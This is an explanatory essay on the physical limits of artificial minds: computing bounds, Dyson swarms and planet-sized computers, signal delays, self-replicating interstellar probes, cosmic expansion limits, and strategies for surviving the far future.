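Quantum mechanics limits how fast a computer can run, even one that erases nothing and so isn't bound by Landauer's limit. A system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a clearly distinguishable state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. It can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second.

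Lloyd applied this to a one-kilogram computer the size of a laptop. He counted all of its mass as energy, using E = mc², which gives 9 × 10¹⁶ joules and a maximum of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Splitting the energy among more processors doesn't raise the total, because each one then runs more slowly.

To reach this speed, the computer would have to turn all its matter into energy. Lloyd describes its memory as a plasma at about a billion degrees, like a thermonuclear explosion. It would also make errors, and even at a rate of only one in every ten billion operations, correcting them would require the one-litre computer to take in energy and shed heat through its surface at 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun.

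Designers would run out of power and cooling long before they reached Lloyd's bound. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter, storing about one bit on each atomic nucleus, could perform around 10⁴⁰ operations a second. Even at that lower rate, if each operation erased one bit at 300 K, the kilogram would use 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, over a million times humanity's present energy use.

The bound may also be too high. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* (2005) argues that gravity lowers it by three orders of magnitude for parallel computers and by nine for serial ones. This makes little difference if heat is the main constraint.

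### Dyson swarms and nested shells

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with solar collectors. A Dyson swarm is a huge number of these collectors, each in its own orbit. If they carry computers, the swarm becomes a single computer that runs on nearly all of the star's light.

The swarm must also release as much energy as it absorbs, which determines how large it must be. A surface at 300 K radiates at most 460 watts per square metre. To shed the Sun's full output at that temperature, the swarm would need the area of a sphere 1.7 times as wide as the Earth's orbit. Colder computers erase more bits per joule but radiate much less heat from the same area. Cooling the swarm from 300 K to 6 K would multiply the erasures by 50 and the radius by 2,500. Sandberg calculated the best radius for a shell that cools only by radiating as 6.8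 × 10¹⁴ metres, or 26 light-days. He dismissed it as impractical because of the material it would need and the signal delays.

Robert Bradbury proposed nesting several shells inside one another like Russian dolls, a design he called a Matrioshka brain. Each shell would run on the waste heat of the shell inside it. Bradbury (1999) imagined it using the whole output of a star and all the useful building material of a solar system, around 10²⁶ kilograms. Big Think's *Why create a Matrioshka Brain* describes shells reaching from inside Mercury's orbit to beyond Neptune's. It says the outermost would be as cold as interstellar space, but a shell at Neptune's distance that carried the Sun's full output would be warmer, at about 70 K.

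Nesting helps less than it might seem to. Suppose heat enters a shell at temperature T₁ and leaves at T₂. If P is the star's power, the most bits the shell can erase each second is:

P(1/T₂ − 1/T₁) / (k ln 2)

Adding this up over all the shells cancels the intermediate temperatures and leaves only those of the star and the outermost shell. One perfect shell in the outermost position would therefore do as well as the whole set. Nesting helps because real energy converters are imperfect, and an outer shell can use what an inner one wastes. In *M-Brains trump J-Brains* (1999), Bradbury argued that his design would also outperform a solid computer the size of Jupiter, which would melt if it used all of a star's power and would waste most of its energy pumping coolant. He never worked out his designs in engineering detail. In a mailing-list reply that December, he called his paper "more a collection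 of notes" and agreed that growing larger brings diminishing returns.

### Planet-sized computers

Packing everything into one body instead shortens the delays but makes cooling much harder, because heat production grows with volume while heat loss grows only with surface area. A human brain produces about 15,000 watts per cubic metre. By Sandberg's formula, a solid ball producing heat at that rate would have a surface temperature of 1,000 K at a radius of only 11 metres.

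Sandberg therefore made his planet-sized design, Zeus, almost entirely reversible. It is a diamond-like sphere with a radius of 9,000 km and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth, kept at 4 K. It couldn't be much bigger, since diamond would start to collapse under its own weight at a radius of about 9,800 km. Only one in a hundred of its connections is long, but the wiring still takes up about 2,200 times as much space as the processors. The processors form a layer 1,350 metres thick at the surface, and the interior is nearly all wiring.

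He compared Zeus with Uranos, a Dyson swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun. Some of his printed totals don't follow from his inputs, so the power, erasure and memory figures in this table are recalculated from those inputs.

| | Zeus | Uranos |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 10²⁵ kg | 1.7 × 10²⁶ kg |
| Working temperature | 4 K | 395 K |
| Power | 10¹⁰ watts | 1.1 × 10²⁶ watts |
| Bits erased per second | 2.6 × 10³² | 3 × 10⁴⁶ |
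| Memory | 7 × 10⁴⁵ bits | 2 × 10⁵⁰ bits |
| Typical signal delay | 0.04 seconds | 11 minutes |

The memory figures assume the density Drexler estimated for molecular storage, 5 × 10²¹ bits per cubic centimetre. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), Moravec guessed that a brain's equivalent would fit into less than 10¹⁵ bits. At that size, Zeus could store at least 7 × 10³⁰ of them. But if each made 10¹⁹ erasures a second, Zeus could run only 26 trillion at once, so nearly all would have to stay paused unless they ran reversibly or very slowly. Uranos could run about a hundred trillion times as many. Sandberg suggested combining the designs, so that the swarm would do the processing and bodies like Zeus would orbit outside it as archives.

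His third design, Chronos, is much more doubtful. It would squeeze half the mass of a star cluster into a ball of quark matter 100 km in radius, where switches could work at the speed of nuclear reactions. A non-rotating object of that mass becomes a black hole if its radius is below about 740,000 km. Sandberg relied on spin to prevent the collapse, but that seems implausible for an object thousands of times smaller than this limit.

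### Speed against size

A faster mind experiences every outside delay as longer. For a mind running a million times faster than a human one, a one-second wait lasts 11.6 subjective days. The table gives one-way delays for signals travelling at the speed of light.

| Distance | Actual delay | At 1,000 times human speed | At 1,000,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 metres | 0.1 microseconds | 0.1 milliseconds | 0.1 seconds |
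| Width of the Earth | 0.04 seconds | 43 seconds | 12 hours |
| Earth to Moon | 1.3 seconds | 21 minutes | 15 days |
| Earth to Sun | 8.3 minutes | 6 days | 16 years |
| Width of Neptune's orbit | 8.3 hours | 11 months | 950 years |
| Nearest star | 4.2 years | 4,200 years | 4.2 million years |

The same delays occur inside a mind. A human mind acts as a whole over a few hundred milliseconds at most. Sandberg estimates that a similar mind running at human speed could spread over about 30,000 km before signal delays forced it to slow down. At a million times human speed, the limit shrinks to 30 metres.

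A mind that small would be hard to cool. Under the same assumptions as before, a brain's worth of computing at a million times human speed needs at least 29 kilowatts, and that much heat is easy to remove. But if the hardware were 100,000 times less efficient than the Landauer limit, the more efficient end of Garner and Vedral's estimate, it would need about 3 billion watts. A ball 30 metres wide with a surface at 1,000 K can radiate only about 160 million watts. Pumped coolant and large external radiators would help, but making such minds common would require much more efficient hardware.

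### One mind or many?

Sandberg measures how spread out a system is by counting the processing steps that each part completes while a signal crosses the whole. The count is about 1 for a human brain and was about 3 for the internet of 1999. For his hypothetical computers Zeus and Uranos, it is around 4 × 10¹⁰ and nearly 10¹⁵. Lloyd's one-litre computer is extremely dense but still scores about 10¹⁰ on a similar measure. Lloyd found that a computer would have to be as compact as a black hole before it stopped working in parallel.

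Sandberg thinks a very large mind could still be a single mind. In the human brain, fast low-level systems handle most tasks, and slower high-level ones step in when necessary. Consciousness lags behind events by several hundred milliseconds, yet people feel that they act in the present. A giant mind might have many more levels, with a slow top level that experiences itself as unified. He adds that people still feel like one person after surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves of their brain. That example is weaker than he suggests, since some philosophers cite the same patients as evidence for two minds in one head.

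The delays in a Dyson swarm are also of a different order. If the swarm needed ten messages, one after another, to reach a decision, the exchange would take less than two hours, and a distant observer might see a single agent. In that time, any part running at a million times human speed would live through about 200 years. It would gather memories that the rest of the swarm didn't share, and perhaps projects of its own, so the swarm would be more like a civilisation with slow communication than like a person.

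The swarm's parts don't have to run that fast. If they all ran a million times slower than a human, an 11-minute delay would feel like less than a millisecond, and the swarm could be as closely integrated as a brain. It would need far less power to run the same number of minds, but nearby rivals or events could move much faster than it did. The speed that designers choose therefore partly determines whether a large system is one mind or many.

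A mind spread between stars would have to slow down much more to stay unified. A message to the nearest star and its reply take more than eight years in total. For that round trip to feel like a tenth of a second, the mind would have to run more than two billion times slower than a human. Otherwise its branches would have to act on the instructions and values they had when they left.

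## How far and how fast could artificial minds spread?

Physics allows travel between the stars, but chemical rockets are far too slow. A rocket's final speed rises only with the logarithm of the fuel it carries, and the exhaust leaves the engine at about 4 km a second. *Propellantless space exploration* (2025) gives the extreme example of a rocket that burns the mass of the whole observable universe to push a single proton, which would reach only 735 km a second, about 0.2% of the speed of light.

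According to *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025), a trip to the nearest star, Proxima Centauri, would take around 100,000 years at the speed of New Horizons, the NASA craft that flew past Pluto. Project Daedalus, a 1978 design for a fusion rocket, could in theory reach 12% of light speed. Breakthrough Starshot, a proposal to push tiny sails with lasers on Earth, aims for 20%, which would cut the trip to about two decades.

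### Why machines suit the journey

The energy needed to reach a given speed rises in proportion to mass, so a light traveller has a great advantage. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) point out that a ship full of human couples with an onboard factory would already count as a self-replicating probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from local material at its destination. Such a ship would weigh thousands of tonnes, whereas a stored mind weighs almost nothing. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a gram of diamond could hold 5 × 10²² bits, with two kinds of carbon atom serving as 0 and 1. If storing a brain takes 100 terabytes, the gram could hold about 60 million brains.

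A probe could also hibernate on a long trip, which *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) suggests would save energy and limit wear. Travelling 100 light-years at 1% of light speed takes 10,000 years, twice the length of recorded history, and nobody knows how to suspend a human being for that long.

The probe needs to carry only enough equipment to start building. It could mine an asteroid, make larger tools, and then build the computers that would run the stored minds.

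### Launching towards every reachable galaxy

Armstrong and Sandberg used exploratory engineering to estimate what it would take to send such probes to every galaxy within reach. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does, including self-replication and intelligence, and to automate any task. Their plan has six steps:

1. Take Mercury apart. Machines begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface and use a tenth of the power to throw material into space. Turning each load into working collectors takes five years. On these figures, the first square kilometre supplies material for about 670 more in its first five years. The planet is gone in 31 years, and most of its mass leaves in the last four.
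2. Build a Dyson swarm. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, comes to 3.9 kg per square metre, which is ample for thin mirrors. The swarm turns a third of the Sun's output into useful power.
3. Make the replicators, the parts that will copy themselves. Armstrong and Sandberg assume 30 grams each, reasoning that a one-gram acorn can already build a large structure. As an upper limit they take 500 tonnes, from a conservative design that the engineer Robert Freitas published in 1980.
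4. Attach a rocket to each replicator for braking at the far end.
5. Launch the probes with fixed machinery, such as magnetic guns or lasers, so that they carry no fuel for speeding up. Half of the energy reaches the probe.
6. Send spares, because dust will destroy some of the probes.

Braking determines the size of the probe. If m₀ is its mass before braking and m₁ its mass afterwards, the speed v it can lose is:

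v/c = tanh(u ln(m₀/m₁))

Here c is the speed of light and u measures how well the engine turns fuel into thrust. The value of u is about 0.04 for nuclear fission, 0.08 for fusion and 0.57 for antimatter. The mass ratio grows exponentially as u falls. To stop from half the speed of light using fission, a probe must be about a million times as heavy as its replicator.

| Braking rocket | Cruising speed | Mass at launch | Bright galaxies in reach | Energy given to the probes | Time for the swarm to supply it |
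|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% of light speed | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 1.1 × 10²⁹ joules | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 5.3 × 10²⁹ joules | 2.3 hours |
| None | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 9.0 × 10²⁸ joules | 24 minutes |

The antimatter row includes the energy for making the fuel, but assumes a very efficient factory. The last row is the least realistic because it relies on the expansion of the universe to slow the probes, which works only for the most distant galaxies.

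With 500-tonne replicators, collecting the energy would take between about 750 and 11,400 years, which is still short on a cosmic scale. But fission-powered probes this heavy would need more than 10²⁰ kg of uranium, and Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that Mercury contains only about 3 × 10¹⁵ kg.

### What the expansion of the universe puts out of reach

Gravity holds a group of galaxies together, but the space between groups is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. Light sent today will therefore never catch up with the most distant galaxies. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates how far it can get. If a(t) is the size of the universe at time t compared with today, the distance is:

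r = ∫ c dt / a(t), from now to the end of time

Because a(t) eventually grows exponentially, the integral has a finite value, 16.5 billion light-years in today's distances. Ord calls the region inside that radius the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5% of those in the observable universe. This count is higher than any in the table above because light travels farther than the probes and Armstrong and Sandberg counted only bright galaxies.

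A ship that keeps up half the speed of light can travel about 8.2 billion light-years, half as far as light can. Armstrong and Sandberg's fission probes would travel only about 4 billion light-years, because they coast and the expansion of the universe gradually slows them. Probes that stopped along the way to refuel and relaunch could reach roughly eight times the volume of space that coasting probes could.

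Each year of delay before leaving puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach, which is only one part in five billion of the total.

| Delay before departure | Reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |
| 150 billion years | all but the Local Group |

Ord concludes that there is no need to rush. A year's delay would be worthwhile if it raised the project's chance of success by even one part in five billion.

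The Local Group, the roughly 55 galaxies bound by gravity to the Milky Way, will lose contact with every other group in about 150 billion years. The other groups will become isolated from one another at about the same time. Ships limited to 2% of light speed could no longer cross between groups after about 80 billion years. Until then, neighbouring groups could exchange hundreds of messages and replies. The farthest travellers would lose contact with home much sooner. A ship that sets out today and goes beyond 8.2 billion light-years can never return, and no signal it sends from there will ever reach home.

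These limits depend on the density of dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, staying constant. *ΛCDM* (2025) reports that measurements of more than 20 million galaxies by the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, combined with other data, give moderately strong evidence that this density varies. In one model that Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025) fitted to such data in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, the universe may eventually collapse. But the evidence could be misleading. Macpherson and Valogiannis (2026), in *On the potential for inhomogeneities to mimic an evolving dark energy*, simulated a universe with constant dark energy and found that one of 20 observers in it would have inferred values like the measured ones because matter is unevenly spread. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Dark Energy in the DESI Era*, consider it unresolved whether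 the cause is new physics or measurement error.

If the acceleration fades and the universe keeps expanding, there may be no limit to how many galaxies ships can reach. If dark energy instead grows denser, it could eventually tear even atoms apart.

### A timetable for one galaxy

Filling the Milky Way doesn't depend on dark energy. Suppose each probe flies 10 light-years to another star and spends 500 years there making copies, the replication time Freitas estimated. The far side of the galaxy is about 75,000 light-years away, so the leading probes need 7,500 hops. The table also shows the time for a direct flight and for stops ten times as long.

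| Cruising speed | Direct flight | 500-year stops | 5,000-year stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of light speed | 7.5 million years | 11 million years | 45 million years |
| 10% | 750,000 years | 4.5 million years | 38 million years |
| 50% | 150,000 years | 3.9 million years | 38 million years |

Above about 10% of light speed, faster ships would hardly speed up the spread unless the stops also got shorter. Making enough probes would take relatively little time. If their number doubled at each stop, 38 rounds would produce one for each of the galaxy's 250 billion stars, and at 10% of light speed those rounds would take 23,000 years.

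Armstrong and Sandberg prefer direct flights. A probe that reaches a new galaxy would build its own Dyson swarm and launch probes toward nearly every star at once, so two or three generations would be enough. The forum post *[Crosspost] Relativistic Colonization* objects that a probe could save tens of thousands of years per galaxy by gathering material and copying itself in flight. But the probe would have to accelerate that material to its own speed, which at 99% of light speed takes about six times the energy contained in the material's mass. The post concedes that probes might have to stop for supplies.

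A steady advance also assumes that every colony sends out more probes. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) describes models in which some colonies never send any or die before they can. Settlement then forms clusters with unvisited regions between them. Ellery answers that these models describe populations looking for somewhere to live, whereas probes need only raw materials and would search every system. That difference removes one reason for gaps, but a line of probes could still fail or receive orders to stop.

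### Can anyone build a self-replicating probe?

Theorists have proved that a self-replicating machine can exist, but *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) notes that building one has turned out to be harder. A useful one would need sophisticated factories and enough intelligence to adapt its design to the materials it found.

The closest thing to a practical design is a small probe that could copy most of itself. Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, estimate that it could reproduce 70% of its own mass using current and near-term technology. It would bring the microchips for its copies from home. A probe launched with chips for ten copies could lead to only ten, even if it passed some of the chips on to its copies. The probes therefore could not multiply exponentially, which would greatly slow their spread. To spread through a galaxy, they would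 need to make chips or find a substitute that is easier to manufacture.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that expansion doesn't require perfect self-replication. Probes could combine partial copying with repairs, scavenged parts and spares, and well-developed sites could occasionally launch new probes. This seems a more believable way to explore nearby stars than perfect self-replication. But some sites would still have to make every component, or the network would depend on shipments from home.

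Living cells show that self-replication is possible, but they don't build rockets, and living things grow in far less harsh conditions than those on an asteroid. Ellery is more optimistic and expects self-replicating machines soon, though he heads a research centre devoted to them, so he is an advocate as well as an expert. He argues that error-correcting codes for the probes' instructions and precise measurement of their parts could stop copying errors from building up and disabling the probes. He also proposes limiting the number of generations to keep the probes from evolving. But crossing the galaxy in 10-light-year hops takes 7,500 generations, so a much lower limit would stop the expansion early unless the probes made longer flights.

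### Would the probes survive the dust?

Even microscopic dust is dangerous to a probe travelling at 20% of light speed. Hoang (2016), in *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium*, calculated that dust would wear away about half a millimetre of the probe's surface if it passed through roughly as much gas and dust as lies on the way to the nearest stars. If dust were equally dense everywhere, the probe would lose about 1.2 mm on a 10-light-year hop and about 9 metres on a direct flight across the galaxy. Probes making short hops are therefore much easier to shield, although the crossing takes longer.

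Besides the average wear, single dust grains would punch holes in a craft or leave craters, according to *Science from the In Situ Exploration of the Proxima Centauri System* (2026). Direct evidence is scarce. The impact experiments cited in *Interstellar communication. VII. Benchmarking inscribed matter probes* (2017) used speeds of 3–7 km a second, roughly ten thousand times slower than such a craft would travel. *Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar flight* (2020) describes it as doubtful that anyone could protect the craft without a thick shield in front.

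Space between galaxies is much emptier, but the flights are far longer. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that one large enough grain destroys a probe. If d is the distance, A the area the probe presents to the dust and ρ the number of dangerous grains per unit volume, the number of probes needed for one to arrive is:

R = e^(dAρ)

"Eternity in Six Hours" calculates that about 31 probes, rounded up to 40, must be sent to each of the farthest galaxies at 99% of light speed for an average of one to survive collisions with dust. The paper says it has probably overestimated the dust, but it also calls this one of the weakest parts of the plan. With ten times as many dangerous grains, the number would rise to 31¹⁰, or hundreds of trillions of probes for a single galaxy.

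The assumed cross-sectional area is just as important. The estimate uses one square centimetre, on the assumption that a probe could fold up tightly while coasting. A 35-tonne fission probe that narrow would be about 18 km long even if it were solid uranium. A shorter, wider probe would hit far more dust grains, so it would need a shield or the ability to survive much bigger impacts.

Armstrong and Sandberg expect the probes to repair minor damage, so some of their machinery must still work after flights of up to billions of years. No human-made device has been tested for anywhere near that long.

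### Can they stop?

Starshot's craft have no brakes and would fly past their target. Armstrong and Sandberg's fission rockets could stop only if they released 90% of the energy theoretically available from their uranium. At 50%, which they say current reactor designs could exceed, the 35-tonne probe would grow to about 3,500 tonnes. A magnetic sail, which brakes by pushing against a galaxy's magnetic field, might remove most of that mass, but they exclude it from the plan as too speculative.

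Slower probes can be much lighter at launch. By the same formula, a fission probe travelling at 10% of light speed needs to start only about 12 times as heavy as the equipment it delivers, instead of a million times. Probes at that speed could still cross the Milky Way in 4.5 million years, including 500-year stops. Settling one galaxy is therefore a much safer forecast than reaching billions of them, though both depend on probes that can copy themselves.

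### Would anyone send them?

*Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence* (2026) cites Freeman Dyson's view that interstellar travel was "a problem of motivation and not of physics". *A Less Terrifying Universe?* is more sceptical, arguing that shipping goods home would hardly ever be profitable, so the main benefit of a probe is the knowledge it sends back, which has to outweigh the cost and risk. A civilisation might reasonably decide that a few probes were enough.

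This reasoning covers only what the senders receive. Someone who wants more minds to exist, or wants a copy of themselves to live elsewhere, achieves that goal at the destination. Armstrong and Sandberg add other motives, such as escaping a dominant group, surviving a local disaster, or arriving before a rival. Their main point is that these motives needn't be common, because if many groups have the means to launch, expansion happens unless all of them decline or somebody stops those that don't.

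Launching one 35-tonne fission probe would take about 10²¹ joules, roughly two years of humanity's present energy use, so few groups could do it today. A Dyson swarm could supply that energy in less than a hundredth of a millisecond, so even a small share of its power would be enough. To prevent expansion, an authority would then have to control every large source of power in the star system for as long as anyone there wanted to leave.

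## How long could artificial minds last, and would they gain by waiting?

Artificial minds need usable energy, from sunlight or any other source, a colder place to release their waste heat, and matter stable enough to compute with. All three change as the universe ages, and they may run out at very different times.

### Energy after the stars

In *A Dying Universe*, Adams and Laughlin (1996) worked out what happens to stars, galaxies and matter if the known laws of physics keep holding. They did not consider life, but their timetable shows what resources a civilisation would have at each stage.

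| Era | Age of the universe in years | Main sources of energy |
|---|---|---|
| Stelliferous | 10⁶ to 10¹⁴ | Nuclear fusion in stars |
| Degenerate | 10¹⁵ to 10³⁷ | Dark matter, rare stellar collisions, decaying protons |
| Black hole | 10³⁸ to 10¹⁰⁰ | Radiation from evaporating black holes |
| Dark | After 10¹⁰⁰ | Almost nothing except stray particles meeting |

The smallest stars burn their hydrogen so slowly that they last about 10 trillion years. After about 100 trillion years, the galaxy will have no gas left to make new stars in the ordinary way. It will then contain mostly white dwarfs, the burnt-out cores of stars, and brown dwarfs, which were too small to ignite. Occasionally, two brown dwarfs will collide and form a small new star. By about 10¹⁹ years, near misses between stars will have thrown most of them out of the galaxy, so a civilisation that wanted to stay together would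 have to adjust its orbits.

A white dwarf could keep giving off heat by capturing dark matter. If dark matter consists of heavy particles that destroy each other when they meet, as Adams and Laughlin assumed, each white dwarf would produce roughly 10¹⁵ watts, about 75 times humanity's present energy use, and stay at about 63 K. The supply would last until about 10²⁵ years.

The next energy source depends on whether protons decay, which nobody has observed. Adams and Laughlin use a proton lifetime of 10³⁷ years, a representative value from a wide range. With that lifetime, a white dwarf would produce about 400 watts at a surface temperature of 0.06 K. Erasing a bit takes very little energy at that temperature. By the formula for nested shells, a shell four times as wide as the star, at half its temperature, could erase up to 7 × 10²⁶ bits a second. At 10¹⁹ erasures a second per brain, the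 star could run 70 million minds at human speed.

However, the computers would be made of protons and neutrons too. A kilogram of hardware would lose one of these particles about every 17 billion years, which is easy to repair, but after 10³⁷ years nearly two-thirds of it would be gone. Black holes would still be giving out energy long after that. One with the mass of the Sun takes about 10⁶⁵ years to evaporate, at an average of less than 10⁻²⁵ watts. Ordinary atoms would have disappeared, so it is hard to see what anyone would use to build a collector for that energy.

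If protons are stable, matter lasts far longer but doesn't keep its shape. Dyson (1979), in *Time Without End*, calculated that atoms in a cold rock slowly tunnel past one another, so after about 10⁶⁵ years every rock behaves like a liquid. After about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ years, nuclear reactions would have turned all ordinary matter into iron. On the assumption he thought most likely, anything larger than a dust grain would collapse into a black hole after a number of years about 10²⁶ digits long.

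### Dyson's plan for thinking forever

Dyson wanted to know whether life could continue indefinitely on a finite store of energy. He assumed that the universe will expand forever, that the laws of physics don't change and that protons are stable. He also assumed that consciousness depends on the structure of a mind and not on what the mind is made of. If so, life could take whatever form suited a cold universe, perhaps a huge cloud of charged dust grains that signal to one another electrically.

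Dyson's argument depends on a scaling hypothesis. Suppose someone copies a living thing quantum state by quantum state, but multiplies every energy in it by a factor λ and puts the copy in surroundings whose temperature is also multiplied by λ. Dyson proposed that the copy would be alive and have the same experiences as the original, with all its processes running at λ times the original speed. Quantum mechanics makes this plausible, because multiplying every energy in a system by λ also multiplies its rate of change by λ. He admitted that nobody could test the hypothesis.

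Two formulas follow. If T is the creature's temperature at time t, the subjective time it lives through is

u = f ∫ T dt

and the power it uses is

m = k f Q T²

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, and f is about 1/300 per kelvin per second, so that a creature at 300 K has one moment of consciousness a second. Q is the entropy the creature produces in each moment, which Dyson treated as a measure of its complexity. He estimated Q at about 10²³ bits for a human.

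The power a creature uses falls with the square of its temperature because a colder creature thinks more slowly and uses less energy for each thought. A person who uses 200 watts at 300 K would use 0.02 watts at 3 K. She would think a hundred times more slowly, so each subjective second would take 2 joules instead of 200.

A society that keeps cooling can have unlimited subjective time while using a finite amount of energy. Suppose its temperature T falls with time t as t⁻ᵖ. Total subjective time is then proportional to the integral of t⁻ᵖ, which grows without limit if p is at most 1. Total energy use is proportional to the integral of t⁻²ᵖ, which stays finite if p is more than ½. Any p above ½ and up to 1 therefore seems to meet both conditions.

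But the society also has to get rid of its waste heat. Dyson showed that the most heat a given amount of matter can radiate falls as T³, faster than the T² at which the society produces it. Below a certain temperature it would therefore overheat. The limit is roughly

T = (Q/N) × 10⁻¹² K

where N is the number of electrons available to radiate. For a society as complex as present humanity, using the electrons in the Earth's biosphere, it comes to about 10⁻²¹ K. A fixed minimum temperature means a fixed minimum power, and any finite store of energy then runs out.

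His solution was hibernation, in which the society thinks for a while, then sleeps while its radiators continue to shed heat. If the fraction of time it spends awake falls in proportion to its temperature, total subjective time is proportional to the integral of t⁻²ᵖ and total energy use to the integral of t⁻³ᵖ. When p is greater than ⅓ and at most ½, subjective time is unlimited but energy use is finite.

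For example, take ten billion minds that use 200 watts each, start awake all the time at 300 K, and cool with p = 0.4 from the universe's present age. For the whole of the future they need about 4 × 10³⁰ joules, which is five times what they would use in 13.8 billion years at their starting rate, or what the Sun gives off in three hours. When the universe is 10²⁰ years old, they will have lived through about 6 trillion subjective years and will be awake for about a ten-thousandth of the time. Their subjective age never stops growing, but from then on each tenfold increase takes a 100,000-fold increase in the age of the universe.

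### Why the plan probably fails

Astronomers reported in 1998 that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, a possibility Dyson hadn't considered. Two years later, the physicists Krauss and Starkman argued in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that his plan fails in such a universe and probably in any other.

Their clearest argument is that a finite supply of energy allows only a finite amount of experience once space stops getting colder. If dark energy has a constant density, every observer is surrounded by a horizon beyond which nothing can ever reach them, and that horizon fills space with very faint radiation whose temperature never drops. Sandberg and colleagues put that temperature at 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K. A society that tried to go colder would have to run refrigerators, which use more energy than they save, and it can't use the radiation as fuel. Each subjective second therefore uses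 at least a fixed amount of energy.

By Dyson's formulas, a human-like mind at the minimum temperature would use 1.8 × 10⁻³⁰ joules per subjective second, and a kilogram of matter converted entirely to energy would sustain it for more than 10³⁹ subjective years. But each subjective second would take 3.6 × 10²⁴ years. If protons last 10³⁷ years, the mind would experience only about 90,000 subjective years before its hardware decayed. At 10⁻⁸ K it would experience 3 × 10²⁶ subjective years in the same period, using about 800,000 tonnes of matter, so running as cold as possible is a poor choice for a mind with limited time.

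Krauss and Starkman also raise several objections that don't depend on dark energy:

- The alarm clocks would fail. Something has to wake the sleepers, and a clock made from a finite number of particles will eventually break while everyone who could mend it is asleep.
- The sleepers would lose touch with their surroundings. The background radiation thins out so fast that a civilisation receives only a finite number of its photons over the whole future. Radiating heat also becomes very difficult once the thermal energy in a body is smaller than the gaps between its quantum energy levels.
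- Gathering more energy wouldn't help for long. The density of matter falls faster than collecting machines can extend their reach. Even a black hole sweeping up radiation could collect an unlimited amount only if it started with about ten thousand times the mass of the visible universe.
- Reversible computing doesn't solve the problem. A civilisation with finite memory must sooner or later erase something to have a new thought, and a finite system doesn't have enough distinct states for an infinite number of such steps.

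Krauss and Starkman's last objection is the most general, but it also depends most on how they define life. They concede that a mind could perhaps reshuffle the same data forever, but say they wouldn't call that living. They also leave out the detailed calculation for radiating heat from a reversible computer. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) reports that Dyson answered by replacing digital computers with analogue ones, which don't store information in a fixed set of discrete states. The obvious way to keep such a system working is to let it grow with the universe, since a larger body has more closely spaced energy levels. Krauss and Starkman say only that this option has its own challenges, which seems a little hasty. But growth doesn't help against a permanent minimum temperature, and *The Beginning and the End* accepts that the plan fails if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating.

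Krauss and Starkman estimate that physics would still allow civilisations to last more than 10⁵⁰ years, even with metabolisms like ours, unless something such as proton decay ends them sooner.

### Sleeping until the universe is cold

Dyson's sleepers hibernate because they can't shed heat fast enough. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that a civilisation might instead sleep to save its energy for a colder age, hardly thinking at all until then. They call this aestivation, the word for an animal's sleep through a hot summer.

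The Landauer limit is the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, and it is proportional to temperature. In an accelerating universe, the background radiation, now at about 3 K, cools exponentially until radiation from the cosmic horizon dominates after about 1.4 trillion years. The temperature will then be about 10³⁰ times lower than today, so a joule saved until then could erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits. By this estimate, the mass of the Earth, converted to energy then, could power more computation than the mass of the whole observable universe could today.

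A software civilisation could switch itself off during the wait and experience it as an instant. It would lose little fuel, since a typical star turns only about 0.07% of its mass into light over its life. It could also use the time to collect distant matter before the expansion of the universe carries that matter out of reach. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that colonists might collect about 2,700 times the mass of a supercluster, a large group of galaxy clusters, although the journeys would use up more than nine-tenths of the mass within reach.

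They developed the idea to explain why nobody sees alien civilisations, and it needs six assumptions:

1. Some civilisations matured much earlier than humanity.
2. They can expand across large volumes of space and control what is there.
3. They have solved their coordination problems.
4. They can hold their territory against other civilisations.
5. At least some mature civilisations aestivate.
6. A sleeping civilisation is largely invisible.

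A civilisation deciding whether to sleep has to consider coordination and defence, though it can ignore whether it came first and whether anyone can see it. If one faction stays awake and uses up the shared resources, or a neighbour arrives during the sleep, those who waited get nothing. A commenter in the forum thread *in physical eschatology is aestivation a sound strategy* adds that a civilisation may need some answers early to influence how the universe turns out. Another replies that a single star system has plenty of computing power to find those answers, which seems right.

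The gain of 10³⁰ is also much larger than anyone could expect in practice, because a working civilisation heats itself, and the faster it uses energy, the warmer it gets. Sandberg and colleagues imagine one with a radius of 160 million light-years that converts all the ordinary matter in a supercluster into energy. The table shows what it could do at three speeds. The first figure for bits erased is recalculated from the paper's own power and temperature, because the printed figure of 10⁸⁰ doesn't follow from them.

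| Time taken to use the energy | Working temperature | Bits erased | Gain over working at 3 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ years | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K | 2.5 × 10⁹⁰ | 400,000 times |
| 6 × 10⁴⁴ years | 10⁻⁸ K | 2 × 10⁹³ | 300 million times |
| About 10¹³⁰ years | Near 10⁻³⁰ K | 10¹¹⁵ | 10³⁰ times |

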